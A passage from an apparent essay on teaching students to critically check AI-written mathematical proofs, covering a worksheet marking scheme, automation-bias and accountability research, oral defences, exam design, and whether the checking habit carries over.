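| C | Accept | Line 4: x is either rational or irrational, and the proof works in both cases | With b = √3 in line 3, the exponent becomes √6, and nothing shows that the result is rational |
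| D | Reject | Line 3: for n = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4 | The claim fails for n = 3, since 8 < 9. It holds from n = 5: start with 32 > 25 and use line 3, which is true from n = 3 |

Testing examples exposes the error in D but not in B, because B's claim is true. C is included for students who distrust anything unfamiliar. Its proof doesn't need to determine whether x is rational, though leaving this out can look like a gap.

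Each solution is worth five marks: one for (a), two for (b) and two for (c). Students earn marks for (b) and (c) only if their verdict is right.

| Student | A | B | C | D | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything, without valid reasons | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Accepts everything, without valid reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejects everything, but explains and repairs both real errors | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
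| Judges everything correctly and answers (b) but not (c) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A scheme that counted only the errors found would give full marks to the student in the third row, who also rejected two correct proofs. Under the scheme used here, that student gets half marks. On a sheet with four correct solutions, a student who rejected everything would get no marks.

The teacher can also use the verdicts to measure progress. A single sheet is too short to estimate both error rates and d′, but ten like it would give each student 20 incorrect and 20 correct solutions, enough for a rough estimate.

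### Making students answer for their judgment

A written answer does not always show whether the student reached the conclusion themselves. A short oral defence would help establish this, and expecting one might also change how carefully students check the AI's solution. Psychologists have studied this second effect as accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone else.

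Much of the relevant research used a simplified flight simulator. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 undergraduates tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it on 3.9 of them on average.

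Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used this kind of simulation to test accountability. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students who had to answer for other parts of the task didn't show the same improvement. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable.

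The effect isn't universal. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Telling people that they are responsible, as many syllabuses do with students who use AI, may not be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasizing users' responsibility for the final decision didn't help.

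For a course, this suggests grading whether the judgment was right and well supported, so that students have to answer for the judgment itself. Marks for completing the form or working quickly might not have the same effect. Timing probably matters too. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock in which accountability worked best when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views. Teachers should therefore announce an oral defence before students read the solutions, and avoid hinting at the right verdict when they ask questions.

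Teachers don't need to question every student. If a teacher picks a random tenth of the class after each sheet, a student has a 65% chance of being picked at least once in ten sheets. In a class of 60, questioning six students for five minutes each would take half an hour per sheet. None of this research tested students reading proofs, so questioning students at random may have a smaller effect than the flight simulations suggest.

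### When another AI can do the checking

Students who do such an assignment at home can ask another AI to find the errors. Current models would easily solve the sheet above, and a student could copy the verdicts, reasons and repairs. Something like this may already have happened in the courses that Klawa and colleagues studied. Students were supposed to evaluate AI responses together in online discussions, and some complained that classmates had posted replies that looked entirely AI-generated.

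A rule against using AI doesn't prevent this. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) draws on Corbin and colleagues' distinction between changes that depend on students obeying instructions and changes to the assessment itself. Moving the task into a supervised room or an oral exam changes the assessment itself.

Glickenstein proposes devoting 20 to 30% of doctoral students' written qualifying exams to what he calls mathematical judgment, the ability to evaluate claims, definitions and proofs. Students would normally still take these exams without AI. One sample question presents the claim that if a sequence of functions converges at each point and its integrals also converge, then the convergence is uniform. Students have to evaluate the claim, give a counterexample if it is false, and state a similar theorem that is true. The functions x, x², x³ and so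 on, between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. They converge at each point and their integrals shrink to 0, the integral of their limit, but the convergence is not uniform.

For oral exams, Glickenstein suggests presenting a plausible but false proof, or asking "Where exactly is this hypothesis used?" In his rubric, saying that something is wrong without being able to explain or fix it counts as weak evidence of judgment. In coursework, he would let students ask an AI for a proof, then have them mark its unsupported steps and replace them with valid arguments. He doesn't report trying out these proposals.

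Supervision addresses the worry about cheating, but a student might still ask why anyone should learn to check proofs if software does it better. One reason is that reading a proof critically helps students learn the mathematics, which was the purpose of erroneous examples before AI existed. Another is that AI checkers can give conflicting results, as the two apps did in Portugal. A teacher could hand out one proof with two AI reviews, one of which marks a valid line as wrong, and ask students to decide which review is right. As AI reviews become more reliable, the first reason will matter more than the second.

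### Whether the skill carries over

A student who finds every error on a class worksheet may still accept a chatbot's answer at home without reading it, because nobody has asked them to look for errors. None of the courses described above tested whether students checked AI solutions unprompted.

Accountability may have the same limitation. Wilkins points out that most experiments were short, so nobody knew how long its effects last. Students who check carefully because they might have to defend their verdict could stop checking when the course ends. Frequent errors in the worksheet solutions could also leave them too suspicious of a chatbot that is nearly always right.

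Teachers could reduce the gap by moving gradually towards ordinary AI use. After a few weeks of prepared sheets, students might bring in an AI solution they had used for homework, explain the line they trusted least, and show how they tested it. They would then practice choosing what to check, which is already decided on a prepared sheet.

A proper test would randomly assign students to these assignments or to the same amount of ordinary problem solving. Some weeks later, both groups would use a chatbot for homework that seemed unrelated to the experiment. The researchers would plant errors in a few of the chatbot's answers and compare how many wrong and correct answers each group accepted, to see whether the training had changed their habits. They would need ethical approval to mislead students, and would have to correct the errors before anyone relied on them in an exam.
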